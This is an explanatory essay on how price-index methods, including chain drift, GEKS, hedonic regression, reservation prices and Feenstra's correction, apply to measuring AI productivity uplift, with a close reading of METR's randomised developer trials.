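The chained Laspeyres index shows a 20% price rise, although every price ends where it started. In the first link, the cost of the old basket falls from $20 to $15, a ratio of 0.75. The second link uses the basket bought during the sale, 30 packs of detergent and ten loaves, which cost $25 then and costs $40 afterwards, a ratio of 1.60. The product is 0.75 × 1.60 = 1.20. The index rises because it weights the fall in the detergent price by ten packs and the equal rise by 30. After five such sales, it would be about 2.5.

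The chained Paasche index is off by the same factor in the other direction, at 0.625 × 1.33 = 0.83. The two errors cancel in the Fisher index, which is exactly 1. It passes because the third period is identical to the first, so the second link reverses the first, and the Fisher formula satisfies the time reversal test.

That protection disappears if the household stocks up during the sale. Suppose it buys only two packs in the period after the sale. The Fisher index for the sale is still 0.685, but the link out of the sale is now 1.32 instead of 1.46, which leaves the chained index at 0.905. In the next period, the household goes back to buying ten packs and prices don't change. A link with no price change is always 1, so the index is permanently almost 10% too low. Diewert gives a similar example based on Dutch supermarket records, in which half-price detergent sold about a thousand times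 its usual volume. In that example, the chained Fisher index ends 2% too low and the chained Laspeyres index 87% too high.

In real shopping data, the drift can be large enough to make an index useless. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) used eight years of British household purchases covering 178 categories of groceries and household supplies. A monthly chained Törnqvist index showed prices falling by 16% between 2012 and 2019, while a method free of drift showed a rise of 2.5%. In ten of the categories, the chained index fell by more than half. *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* (Ivancic, Diewert and Fox, 2011) found that the choice between weekly, monthly and quarterly data could change a chained superlative index by almost 30%, and a simpler kind of chained index by more than 46,000%.

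Slow adjustment causes drift in the opposite direction from stockpiling, and is probably more common in AI research. Diewert adapts a case from the 1920s in which one product's price jumps fivefold and shoppers take two periods to finish switching to a substitute. The chained Fisher index stays at 4.27, but a direct comparison of the first and third periods gives 3.56.

The same thing would happen to an engineer who takes a while to work out what AI is good for. Suppose the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, but the engineer still writes five documents for every pull request. The day's output rises to 6.67 documents and 1.33 pull requests, and since the mix is unchanged, old-task uplift, new-task uplift and the Fisher figure are all 1.67x. Some months later, with the same tools, the engineer switches to four of each, and the value of the day's work rises by another 34%.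 No task has become faster in those months, so the second link is 1 and the chained uplift stays at 1.67x. A direct Fisher comparison of the first and last days gives the true figure, 2.24x.

Engineers who expect a better model next month may also stockpile tedious tasks for it, as developers in METR's experiment held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The tasks done in a month spent clearing that backlog are a poor sample of what engineers will do later.

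Chained results also depend on the order of changes between the two dates. Suppose coding fills 80% of a laboratory's working time when AI doubles the speed of coding. On the Cobb-Douglas rule, the gain is 2^0.8, or 1.74x. The laboratory then changes its research programme so that reports fill 80% of the time, and AI doubles the speed of reports, for another 1.74x. The chained uplift is 3.03x. A second laboratory goes through the same changes, but AI speeds up reports first and coding second. Each improvement then applies to work that fills only 20% of the time, so the chained uplift is 1.32x. At both laboratories, every task now takes half as long as it did at the start, so the uplift on any fixed list of tasks would be 2x.

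Economists call this path dependence. It can't arise if people's preferences stay the same, are homothetic, and guide their choices without delay. Fox and colleagues list the usual reasons why real households don't meet these conditions, including seasonal tastes, stockpiling and rising incomes. Stable preferences are even less likely in a research laboratory, which changes its priorities far more often than a household changes its diet.

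### Comparing every period with every other

Statistical agencies increasingly deal with drift through **multilateral** indices, which use all the periods at once. The best known is GEKS, after the initials of Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. To measure the price change from period s to period t, the statistician goes through each period r in the data, calculates the Fisher index from s to r and from r to t, and multiplies the two. With T periods there are T such routes, and the result is their geometric mean:

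GEKS(s, t) = [product over all r of Fisher(s, r) × Fisher(r, t)]^(1/T)

In the detergent example with stocking up, GEKS gives 0.975 for the period just after the sale and exactly 1 for the last period, whereas the chained Fisher index gives 0.905 for both. GEKS can't drift within the set of periods it covers, because linking period s to t and then t to u gives the same result as comparing s with u directly.

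However, each new month of data changes the results for all earlier months, and agencies don't revise published consumer prices. They therefore calculate the index over a moving window of recent months and join each window to the previous one, which lets some drift back in. Diewert names Australia as one country that does this. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Use of transaction data in the Australian CPI* attributes chain drift to the same stocking up during sales. Fox and colleagues got good results from 25-month windows. Using American grocery and drugstore data, Kurtzon found that lengthening a short window often made the drift worse until the window covered at least two years.

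An evaluator who tracks AI uplift can revise old figures freely and so does not need moving windows. Getting the data would be difficult, because GEKS requires a comparison between every pair of periods. Five generations of models would require ten comparisons, whereas a chain needs four, and some of the ten would require people to work with models that companies may have withdrawn.

Every method described so far also needs items that exist in both of the periods it compares. In the British data, only 32% of spending in the last month went on products that households had also bought in the first. A chained index is less affected than a fixed-base one because neighbouring months have far more products in common, but turnover is still a problem. Fox and colleagues found that the rate of product turnover was the best predictor of drift in the windowed indices.

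The example team builds its first dashboards with agents, at 2.5 hours each. If a better model cuts that to one hour the next year, the link between those two years can include the saving. The link to the year before the team had dashboards has to leave them out, so the chain never counts what the team gained from having dashboards at all.

### Pricing the characteristics of a product

Chaining assumes that an item is the same in both periods. To ensure this, statisticians traditionally use the **matched-model** method, recording the price of exactly the same product each month. Landefeld and Grimm compare it to pricing strawberries by weight rather than by the box. Statisticians must supplement this method when products change so often that few stay on sale for long.

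The hedonic method works with the characteristics instead. The statistician collects the prices of many models from two or more periods and fits an equation of this form:

ln(price of model i in period t) = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + d_t + error

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are measurable characteristics of the model, such as weight or power. Each b is roughly the proportional difference in price associated with one more unit of that characteristic. The term d_t is the change in price common to all models that the characteristics don't account for. With d set to zero in the first period, e^(d_t) is the quality-adjusted price index.

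In 1939, Andrew Court, an economist at the Automobile Manufacturers' Association in Detroit, published the first price index called "hedonic". He related the logarithm of a car's price to its weight, wheelbase and horsepower (Goodman 1998, *Andrew Court and the Invention of Hedonic Price Analysis*). For 1925–30, each extra hundred pounds was associated with a price about 4% higher, and each extra unit of horsepower with a price 0.3% higher. On those figures, a car 200 pounds heavier and 20 horsepower stronger than another should cost about 15% more. If it sold in 1930 for what the lesser car had cost in 1925, the index would fall 13%. Between 1925 and 1935, list prices fell from 100 to 64.6, while Court's index fell from 100 to 49.7.

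Court fitted a separate equation to each pair of neighbouring dates and chained the results, because buyers' valuations of car features were shifting. An extra inch of wheelbase was associated with a 2% higher price in the early 1920s, but with almost no difference by 1935–37. A single equation for the whole period would have given wheelbase the same value throughout.

Economists made little use of the idea for 20 years, partly because a regression with 100 observations took so much work on an office calculator. Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961, in a report for a government committee on price statistics. He later credited earlier work, including Fred Waugh's 1928 study of vegetable prices. The Census Bureau adopted the method for new houses in 1968 (Moulton, 2001, *The Expanding Role of Hedonic Methods in the Official Statistics*). Before that, statisticians had largely used builders' costs,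 such as wages and materials, in place of house prices, which in effect assumes that builders never become more productive. Anyone who measures research output by the staff hours and computing power that went into it makes the same assumption about researchers.

Computers came next. Until December 1985, the BEA had no usable price index for them and held their price at 100 in every year. It then worked with IBM to introduce hedonic indices for processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. Moulton reports that the price of computers and related equipment fell by an average of 17.5% a year from 1959 to 2000, a total fall by a factor of about 2,700.

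Small differences in the estimated yearly rate of price change compound into large ones over time. Landefeld and Grimm list two studies of mainframe prices for 1972–84, with estimated declines of 14% and 19% a year. At the first rate, a given amount of computing would cost 16% as much in 1984 as in 1972, and at the second, 8% as much.

### Where the two methods agree, and where hedonics fails

If hedonic equations exaggerated the fall in computer prices, a careful matched-model index should show a smaller fall. Landefeld and Grimm describe a test of this by Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms, who tracked individual personal computers from late 1994 to late 1998 and weighted them by up-to-date sales. Desktop prices fell by 30.6% a year on the matched-model index and 31.0% on the hedonic index. Notebook prices fell by 24.6% and 26.3% a year, respectively.

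They agree because sellers had to cut the prices of machines with the old processor each time a new one came out, so the improvement showed up in the price of an unchanged product. If a seller instead keeps an old model's price fixed, withdraws it, and launches a better one at the same price, the matched-model method records no price change and misses the improvement.

Hedonic equations miss characteristics that nobody measured. The Census Bureau's house index, for example, allows for floor space and bathrooms but may not pick up better or worse building materials. The coefficients also go out of date, so statisticians have to keep re-estimating them, and the method they choose affects the result. A study that estimated a new equation for each year found that personal computer prices fell by an average of 39.8% a year in 1995–99, compared with 33.3% in the BEA's index. A coefficient may reflect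 a seller's market power as well as what buyers think a feature is worth.

Kurtzon tested whether hedonic models can correct drift in chained price indices by predicting products' prices in months when they weren't sold. For 14 kinds of goods, this usually reduced drift in short windows but didn't remove it. For about half of them, filling in every missing price reversed the pattern of drift.

Hedonics is most seriously limited when later products have characteristics that earlier ones lacked. No car in Court's 1925 data had air conditioning, for example. Data from a later year can show how much air conditioning adds to a car's price in that year, which is enough to estimate what a 1925 car without it would sell for then. But estimating what the later car would have sold for in 1925 requires a 1925 price for air conditioning, and there wasn't one. A single equation for both years fills the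 gap by assuming that buyers in 1925 would have valued the feature exactly as later buyers did. When a feature is new, hedonics can therefore price the old basket at both dates, but it needs an assumption like this to price the new basket at the earlier date.

### The price of a language model's output

AI models are a natural subject for hedonic adjustment. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that many AI systems improve substantially without a matching change in price, which defeats methods that assume a stable product. A common way to adjust for this is to ask what it costs, at each date, to buy a given level of performance. A made-up market shows how much the answer can vary. Companies charge for models by the token, a short piece of text, and the scores come from some standard test:

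| Model | Year on sale | Test score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 60 | $10 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 80 | $40 |
| C | 2 | 60 | $1 |
| D | 2 | 80 | $10 |
| E | 2 | 95 | $40 |

A matched-model index shows no change, because A and B cost the same in both years. The lowest price has fallen tenfold for a score of 60 and fourfold for a score of 80. A hedonic equation fitted to A and B in the first year and to C and D in the second gives a 6.3-fold fall, the geometric mean of ten and four. That single figure obscures how much faster prices fell for modest performance than for good performance. Anyone quoting a rate of decline for AI prices therefore has to give the performance level it refers to.

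Model E has no counterpart in the first year, when nobody could have bought a model that scored 95 at any price. Ten extra points doubled the price that year, so extending the line to 95 gives $113, and E's price of $40 would imply a fall by a factor of 2.8. But we can't tell from the prices of weaker models whether the last 15 points would have been worth very little to buyers or a great deal.

If C uses five times as many tokens as A to finish the same job, the tenfold fall in the price of a token is only a twofold fall in the price of the job. A test score is also a less dependable characteristic than horsepower, since a company can train a model for a particular test without improving it as much at the work its customers need.

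Many users pay nothing, and the equation uses the logarithm of price, which is undefined at zero. Coyle and Poquiz cite estimates from 2025 that OpenAI's standard paid service had 15.5 million subscribers, while 400 million people used its models each week. Laboratories are an even harder case, since a researcher at Anthropic who uses an unreleased Claude model isn't buying it. The closest equivalent to a price is the computing power the model takes from other uses.

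Even a perfect price index for AI output would cover only one input to research. If a laboratory already gives its staff as much AI as they can supervise, a tenfold fall in its price would save money but hardly speed up the work.

### Adjusting uplift for the kind of task

The same kind of equation could correct uplift figures for changes in the tasks behind them. The equation would be:

ln(uplift on task i in year t) = d_t + b₁ × length + b₂ × novelty + b₃ × ease of checking + error

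The change in d_t from one year to the next would then measure how much more AI helps with a task of the same length, novelty and ease of checking.

This could matter a lot, because people give AI harder work as models improve. Suppose easily checked tasks take up 80% of the time in a first survey and have an uplift of 4x, while the remaining tasks have an uplift of 1.25x. A year later the uplifts have risen to 5x and 1.5x, but people now divide their time equally between the two kinds of task. With the Cobb-Douglas rule, average uplift falls from 3.2x to 2.7x, even though AI has become more helpful with both. If the mix of tasks is held at the first year's proportions, average uplift rises from 3.2x to 3.9x.

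Kwa makes a simple correction of this type for one characteristic, whether code is low-stakes or high-stakes. This lowers the uplift inferred from Anthropic's code output by less than a fifth.

The correction could be much larger for estimates based on chatbot requests. According to METR's summary of Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, people use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and save 80% of the time on them. That gives a productivity gain of about 17% if the same saving applies to all the work in those categories. If only a fifth of the work in each category resembled the requests people send to Claude, and AI didn't speed up the rest, the gain would be about 3.5%. Data on the length and difficulty of the tasks people do without AI would show which figure is more accurate.

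Such an equation shows less about value when it is fitted to hours instead of prices. Buyers choose between heavier and lighter cars, so the difference in price partly reflects what the extra weight is worth to them. The hours a task takes depend on its difficulty, and a difficult task may be worth little. Adjusted uplift is therefore a better measure of speed on comparable tasks, but it doesn't measure value uplift.

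Researchers would also have to rate novelty by judgement, and their idea of a novel task may shift as AI makes more things routine. People tend to use AI where they expect it to help, so the sample would overstate the uplift unless someone assigned the use of AI at random. The coefficients would probably change faster than those for cars. Task length might sharply reduce uplift when models can work alone for only a few minutes, but hardly matter once they can work for a day, so researchers would need to re-estimate the equation for each generation of models.

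Some features of present-day research had no equivalent before AI, such as the number of agents one person supervises at once. Every task from the earlier period has a value of zero for that feature. The equation can estimate how supervising 50 agents today compares with supervising five, but the hours a researcher without AI would have needed for the same work would still be a guess.

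## Valuing tasks that nobody did before

A price index compares what the same goods cost at two dates, so it can't include a good that first went on sale between them. Economists call this the new-goods problem. Statistical agencies usually wait until they have two prices for the good and then track its price from there. This method leaves out whatever people gained from having the good at all, just as a chained speedup leaves out what the example team gained from having its dashboards.

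The economist John Hicks proposed an answer in 1940. Before a good exists, people buy none of it, just as they would buy none if its price were high enough. Hicks therefore filled in the missing price for the earlier period with the **reservation price**, the lowest price at which demand falls to zero.

Suppose a new fruit goes on sale at $2, and a household buys four a month. It would have paid up to $8 for the first, $6 for the second, $4 for the third and $2 for the fourth, so the reservation price is just above $8. The household gains $12 in all: $6 on the first fruit, $4 on the second, $2 on the third and nothing on the fourth. Economists call this gain consumer surplus. On a graph of price against quantity, it is the area below the demand curve and above the price paid. Multiplying the whole fall from $8 to $2 by four fruits would give $24, twice the true gain, because only the first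 fruit was worth $8 to the household.

The method is simple once someone knows the demand curve, but nobody has ever observed the top of the curve, where the price is so high that sales stop.

### Light, cereal and consumer prices

Measuring what the new good does can sometimes avoid the problem. The economist Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, priced light itself rather than the lamps and fuels that produce it. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the firelight with a light meter. He then did the same with a Roman lamp full of sesame oil. A traditional index follows the price of lamp oil, then gas, then electricity, and misses the fall in the cost of light at each switch. Nordhaus found that traditional indices had overstated the growth in the price of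 light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

Nordhaus then made rough guesses about the error in other prices. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, report that official data show American real wages rising by a factor of 13 between 1800 and 1992, while his guesses imply a factor of 40 or even 190. The economist Charles Hulten replied by working backwards from disposable income per person in 1991, which was about $17,200. In 1991 dollars, the official figures imply an income of $1,300 in 1800, while Nordhaus's factors imply $430 or $90. Bresnahan and Gordon find these lower incomes hard to believe. They suggest that extra light is worth less and less as people get more of it, and that people in 1800 would not have valued modern goods as we do.

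British lighting shows how far a valuation at old prices can go wrong. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, light in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and each person used 6,500 times as much. If someone in 1800 spent 1% of their income on light, the amount a person used in 2000 would have cost 65 times that income at the old price. Average income had risen only 15-fold, so the light would have cost over four times the average income in 2000.

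Nordhaus could make his comparison because people in 1800 already used light. An evaluator could do the same for the example team's dashboards if the dashboards replaced an older way of checking on an experiment, such as reading its log files. The evaluator would compare how many hours the team needed to learn the same facts each way.

For goods without such a common measure, economists have to estimate the demand curve. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, did this for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. He used weekly sales and prices from several American cities to estimate how buyers divided their spending among brands. He estimated a reservation price of $7.14, about twice the average price of $3.48, and a gain to consumers of $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per American. Prices in the data never reached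 $7.14, so this figure relies on extending the curve. Extending it as a straight line from the average price gave a more cautious reservation price, about 65% above that average.

Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal consumption. Hausman calculated that if they all had reservation prices twice their selling prices, an index that ignored their arrival would be about 25% too high. The figure fell to 20% when he allowed for General Mills's power to charge more for its other Cheerios once it sold the new kind. Both figures count the full drop from the reservation price to the selling price on every sale, as the $24 in the fruit example does. With a straight demand curve, the true overstatement would be about half as large.

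Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment published with Hausman's paper, doubted the estimated demand curve. Hausman had assumed that when a brand's price moved in several cities at once, the cause was a change in costs, not demand. This assumption would fail if a national advertising campaign made the brand more popular and shops raised the price at the same time. Sales would hold up despite the higher price, so buyers would seem to care less about price than they did. This would make the curve too steep and the estimated gain too large. Bresnahan accepted that Hausman had used the data to determine which cereals were close substitutes, but thought it unwise to assume away national changes in demand.

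People may also buy something just because it is new. In Bresnahan and Gordon's example, an economist counts a gain when buyers switch to long skirts and another when they switch back to short ones a few years later, so measured welfare keeps rising although nothing has improved. A research team that changes the format of its reports every few months could appear to improve in the same way.

The argument became political when the US Senate Finance Committee asked a group of economists how much the official consumer price index overstated inflation. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) put the overstatement at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Robert Gordon, a commission member, breaks this down in *The Boskin Commission Report and its Aftermath* into 0.6 points from quality improvements and new products and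 0.5 from shoppers switching between goods and between shops.

The commission reached the 0.6 by dividing the index into 27 categories and drawing on existing research for each, sometimes extending a finding to related goods. It found no reason to suspect an error in eight categories. The largest error it estimated was 5.6% a year, for appliances and electronics. It accepted Hicks's theory but didn't estimate consumer surplus. Its allowance for new products mostly covered products that joined the index late. Video recorders, for instance, joined only in 1987. By the time such products joined, their prices had often fallen by 80% or more.

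Critics disagreed about whether the commission's estimate was too high or too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics objected that the commission had paid too little attention to goods that got worse, and that the index already contained large quality adjustments. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought those adjustments might even be too large. Gordon replied that most of the adjustments came from replacing a discontinued item with another, without judging which was better. Others complained that the commission had extended findings too freely from one product to another. Gordon answered that assuming zero error wherever nobody had done research was just as subjective. He conceded that some criticisms might lower the estimate of 0.6 by 0.1, but he thought other parts of the estimate were too low, above all the allowance for new products. Hausman and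 Nordhaus had also criticised the commission for valuing new products too cautiously.

The error due to new goods proved harder to remove than the error due to switching. After the bureau had made seven changes to its methods, four former commissioners told Congress's audit office that an error of 0.73 to 0.9 points remained, mostly from new products and changes in quality (*Update of Boskin Commission's Estimate of Bias*, 2000). Statisticians can use a better formula to account for shoppers who switch between apples and bananas, but they must estimate the value of a new product before any formula can include it.

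### Estimating the gain from spending shares

In 1994, the economist Robert Feenstra published a shortcut that needs no separate demand curve for each new good. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution, ε, is the same between every pair of goods. The statistician calculates an ordinary price index for the goods on sale at both dates, then multiplies it by:

(λ₁/λ₀)^(1/(ε−1))

Here λ₁ is the share of later spending that goes to goods sold at both dates, and λ₀ is the same share of earlier spending. If new goods take 10% of later spending and no old goods have disappeared, λ₁ is 0.9 and λ₀ is 1. The correction then lowers the index by 19% if the elasticity is 1.5, by 10% if it is 2, and by 2.6% if it is 5. It shrinks because a higher elasticity means people switch between goods more easily, so a new good can take a tenth of their spending by being slightly better than the rest, without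 offering something they couldn't get before. If discontinued goods had also taken 10% of earlier spending, the two shares would be equal and there would be no correction.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity ε, which is hard to estimate. As ε falls towards 1, the correction grows without limit, because every good is then close to indispensable in the formula. Hausman also objected to using a single elasticity for all pairs of goods, since Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios are a much closer substitute for Honey-Nut Cheerios than for Shredded Wheat. A model with a single elasticity, estimated at 2.13, gave about three times the consumer gain of his more flexible model. Its reservation price was infinite, because in this formula some people buy a little of the good at any price. The area under the demand curve is still finite, since purchases shrink quickly as the price rises.

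The same reasoning works for hours. Feenstra's correction is what Cunningham's formula for value uplift becomes when AI's speedup on a task is infinite. If new tasks take a share s′ of working time once AI is available, and people have dropped none of their old tasks, the new tasks raise the value of output by the factor:

(1/(1 − s′))^(1/(ε−1))

The example team spends ten of its 400 hours a week on dashboards, or 2.5%. Having dashboards therefore adds 5.2% to the value of its work if the elasticity is 1.5, 2.6% if it is 2, and 0.6% if it is 5. These figures don't depend on how long a dashboard would have taken by hand.

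### Tasks that AI made cheap

Dashboards affect the three measures of uplift very differently. Old-task uplift gives them no weight because the team built none before AI, so it stays at 1.6x however useful they are. New-task uplift is 2.9x with a guess of 50 hours per dashboard and 12.4x with a guess of 1,000 hours, and it has no upper limit.

Following Hicks, the evaluator can use the lowest time per dashboard at which the team, working without AI, would build none. Suppose that time is ten hours. The team would also build none at 50 hours or at 1,000, so its output without AI would be the same in all three cases. New-task uplift is an upper limit on value uplift at any of these figures, and the lowest figure gives the tightest limit. At ten hours per dashboard, the new week's work would have taken 1,000 hours without AI, and the limit is 2.5x.

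Without a reservation price, the usual formulas can fail badly. In Cunningham's example of the machine that turns lead into gold, the price of gold falls by 99%. Suppose a household with an income of $50,000 used to spend $5 a year on gold. At the new price, the gold it used to buy costs five cents, a saving of about 0.01% of its income. But the household now spends $500 a year on gold pans, pipes and gutters, which would have cost $50,000 at the old price. Everything it now buys would have cost $99,500 at the old prices, so it seems to have become almost twice as rich.

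Suppose that the household would otherwise have bought the same things in steel for $600. It has then gained about $100, or 0.2% of its income. The standard methods give these answers:

| Method | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Old purchases at both prices | 0.01% |
| New purchases at both prices | 99% |
| Fisher index | 41% |
| Törnqvist index | 2.4% |
| Constant elasticity, inferred from the two spending shares | 1.0% |

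The true gain lies between the first two figures, as it should, but we learn little from that. The Fisher index is about 200 times too high. Even the last method is five times too high, because the household switches to gold all at once when it becomes cheaper than steel, and no constant elasticity can describe that switch.

METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than its speedup suggests. The name comes from an example in Cunningham's draft, where AI lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota but leaves other car prices unchanged. Someone who would have bought a Toyota now drives a better car, but hasn't gained the full difference between the old prices.

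Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours without it. This 96x speedup seems to double his day's work. But if he would have skipped the reviews rather than spend 20 minutes on them, AI has saved him at most 15 minutes, or about 3% of the day.

The gain is small even for someone who did such reviews before. Suppose a researcher used to average five minutes a day on them, enough for one full review every 96 working days, and still spends five minutes a day now that each review takes five minutes. The Cobb-Douglas rule gives a value uplift of 96^(5/480), or about 1.05x.

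Evaluators should expect more of these tasks as agents improve. METR notes that coding agents can now complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. If such a project takes ten minutes of a researcher's attention, the researcher can start one on a whim, and the recorded total of human hours replaced will grow quickly.

The least useful tasks are a poor guide to the total gain. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that our great-grandparents would think most modern uses of light wasteful. We leave lamps on in empty rooms because light is cheap, but we also gain a great deal from being able to read in the evening. Similarly, a team might look at most of its dashboards only once, but use one of them to find a fault that would have spoiled a month of experiments.

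### Results that no one could have produced by hand

Sometimes a task that people never did before is worth a great deal. Suppose the example team has three days before a large training run begins. Agents read every document in the training data and find a fault that would have ruined the run. The team spends ten hours instructing the agents and checking the result. People would have needed 40,000 hours to read the same documents, far more than the team's ten members could work in three days.

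An experiment that times the same task with and without AI can't include this task, because nobody would finish it without AI. Old-task uplift also leaves it out. If an evaluator drops the task for lack of a comparison, the team seems to have spent ten hours producing nothing. If the evaluator uses the 40,000 hours as the comparison, the speedup is 4,000x. Neither figure reflects the result's value. If the company would have given up 400 hours of the team's work to avoid the ruined run, the gain is 390 hours, almost a full week for all ten people.

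Economists faced a similar problem with early computers. Bresnahan and Gordon describe a study in which Shane Greenstein counted a computer as a new good if it could do a task that no earlier machine could. Two small computers can't always do the work of one large one, so the falling price of computing power reflects only part of the benefit. Greenstein found that the wider range of possible tasks accounted for as much as half of the gains to computer users in the 1970s.

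The training-data check and the literature review look alike in a log of AI use. Both took little human time, and doing either by hand would have taken far longer than anyone would have agreed to spend. But that limit was 400 hours for the check and 20 minutes for the review.

### Finding a task's reservation price

The most direct way to find a reservation price is to make a task take longer and watch when people stop doing it. Cunningham suggests making people solve tedious on-screen puzzles for several minutes before each task, or slowing down the AI's replies. Suppose the example team builds four dashboards a week when each takes 2.5 hours, two when extra chores raise that to 3.75 hours, and none at five hours. The area under this demand curve and above 2.5 hours is ½ × 4 × 2.5 = 5, so the dashboards are worth five hours a week more than the time they take, about 1% of the team's time.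 If an hour of the team's work produces about twice as much with AI as without it, five hours now correspond to ten hours before AI, the figure used above for the upper limit of 2.5x.

The experimenter must assign the extra burden at random. If AI replies are slow mainly on days when everyone is rushing to meet a deadline, people will keep using AI despite the delay, and the demand curve will look too steep for the same reason Bresnahan gave for cereal. The burden must also be large enough that some people stop using AI, or the reservation price will have to be extrapolated beyond the data, as Hausman's was. A slow reply may be only a small burden if the researcher can work on something else while waiting. Puzzles avoid this problem because they take up the person's time.

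Another approach is to ask what people would accept in return for giving up AI. This covers all the new tasks without having to list them. Bresnahan and Gordon describe a similar thought experiment, in which someone can spend $1,000 from either the 1893 or the 1993 Sears mail-order catalogue. By official figures, prices rose more than tenfold between those years. But they expect that most people would need only three, five or seven times as much money to live as well in 1993, because the later catalogue offers so many things that the earlier one lacked. Greenblatt's test for researcher uplift similarly has a company weigh AI against faster staff.

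Such choices can overstate the gain once people have reorganised their lives around the new good. Losing the car would be a disaster for someone in a modern suburb, but Bresnahan and Gordon note that our grandparents were not so badly off without one, because they could walk to the shops. A laboratory that has stopped training people to write code by hand might likewise lose more by giving up agents now than it gained by adopting them. Asking before the reorganisation, or offering the laboratory enough time to change back, would be more informative. Surveys that ask staff about giving up AI also measure its value to them personally, which may differ from its value to their employer.

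A manager's budget decisions can put limits on the value of a task that people couldn't do at all. Suppose a manager approves the training-data check for $20,000 of computing power but would refuse it at $60,000. If an hour of the team's time costs the company $100, the check is worth between 200 and 600 hours to the manager. The manager decides without knowing whether the agents will find a fault, so the range reflects the average value of such checks. An individual check is worth far more if it saves a training run and may be worth very little if it finds nothing.

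## Randomised experiments with and without AI

The examples so far used assumed hours. An experimenter can measure real hours by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, then comparing how long the two groups of tasks take. If people choose for themselves, they give AI the tasks that suit it, which biases the comparison. METR ran two such trials with software developers, one in early 2025 and one that began in August 2025. Both tested tools that are now several generations old.

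### The trial of early 2025

For the earlier trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and earned $150 an hour for taking part. The trial had four steps:

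1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.
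4. The developer did the work, usually had a colleague review it, made any changes the colleague asked for, and reported the total time.

Here the tasks were listed before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change their number. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done, for instance by making code wordier.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies, checking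 the output and doing nothing visible.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. The developers knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less, and the projects were large and had strict standards. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates that if further trials varied as much as those in medicine and economics, their results might range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to tasks taking 193% more. The trial is good evidence that AI slowed these 16 developers down in the spring of 2025, but weak evidence about anyone else.

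### A negative number that means a saving

In August 2025, METR (2026) began another experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied, and some were smaller and younger. The coin flip worked as before, but developers were now paid $50 an hour.

METR reports the change in time, which is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. A negative figure therefore means that AI saved time. The equivalent uplift is 1/(1 + change in time):

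| Group | Change in time (95% interval) | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

METR's announcement reports the middle result as "a speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18% less time but sounds like a slowdown. Apparently because of this wording, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as "essentially unchanged" from the slowdown in the earlier trial. Other people read the figure as an 18% boost to productivity. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to that reading because METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. An 18% boost is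 also slightly too low, since finishing in 18% less time means getting 22% more done per hour.

### Who and what went missing

Between the two trials, many open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them refused to do half of their work without AI. METR therefore lost the developers who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, because they might be randomly assigned to be done without it.

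Both kinds of refusal make AI look less helpful than it is, if developers are roughly right about where it helps. In early 2025 they were wrong about whether it helped at all, though their judgement may have improved by the August trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, against 5% on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after noticing that high cutoffs gave bigger differences, so the pattern may be partly luck.

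A trial can greatly understate the uplift from AI if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, measured by how long it would take without AI. The developer submits 80 hours of it, on which AI saves 18% of the time, and holds back the other 20, which the developer can do ten times as fast with AI. The trial would measure an uplift of 1.22x, while the uplift on all the work is 100/67.6, or 1.48x.

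As a rough correction, TFD assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled those AI had helped most. This raised the estimated overall speedup from 6% to 20%. These assumptions were meant to be generous, but they can't allow for savings larger than any in the sample, and cutting a job from 20 hours to two would save far more.

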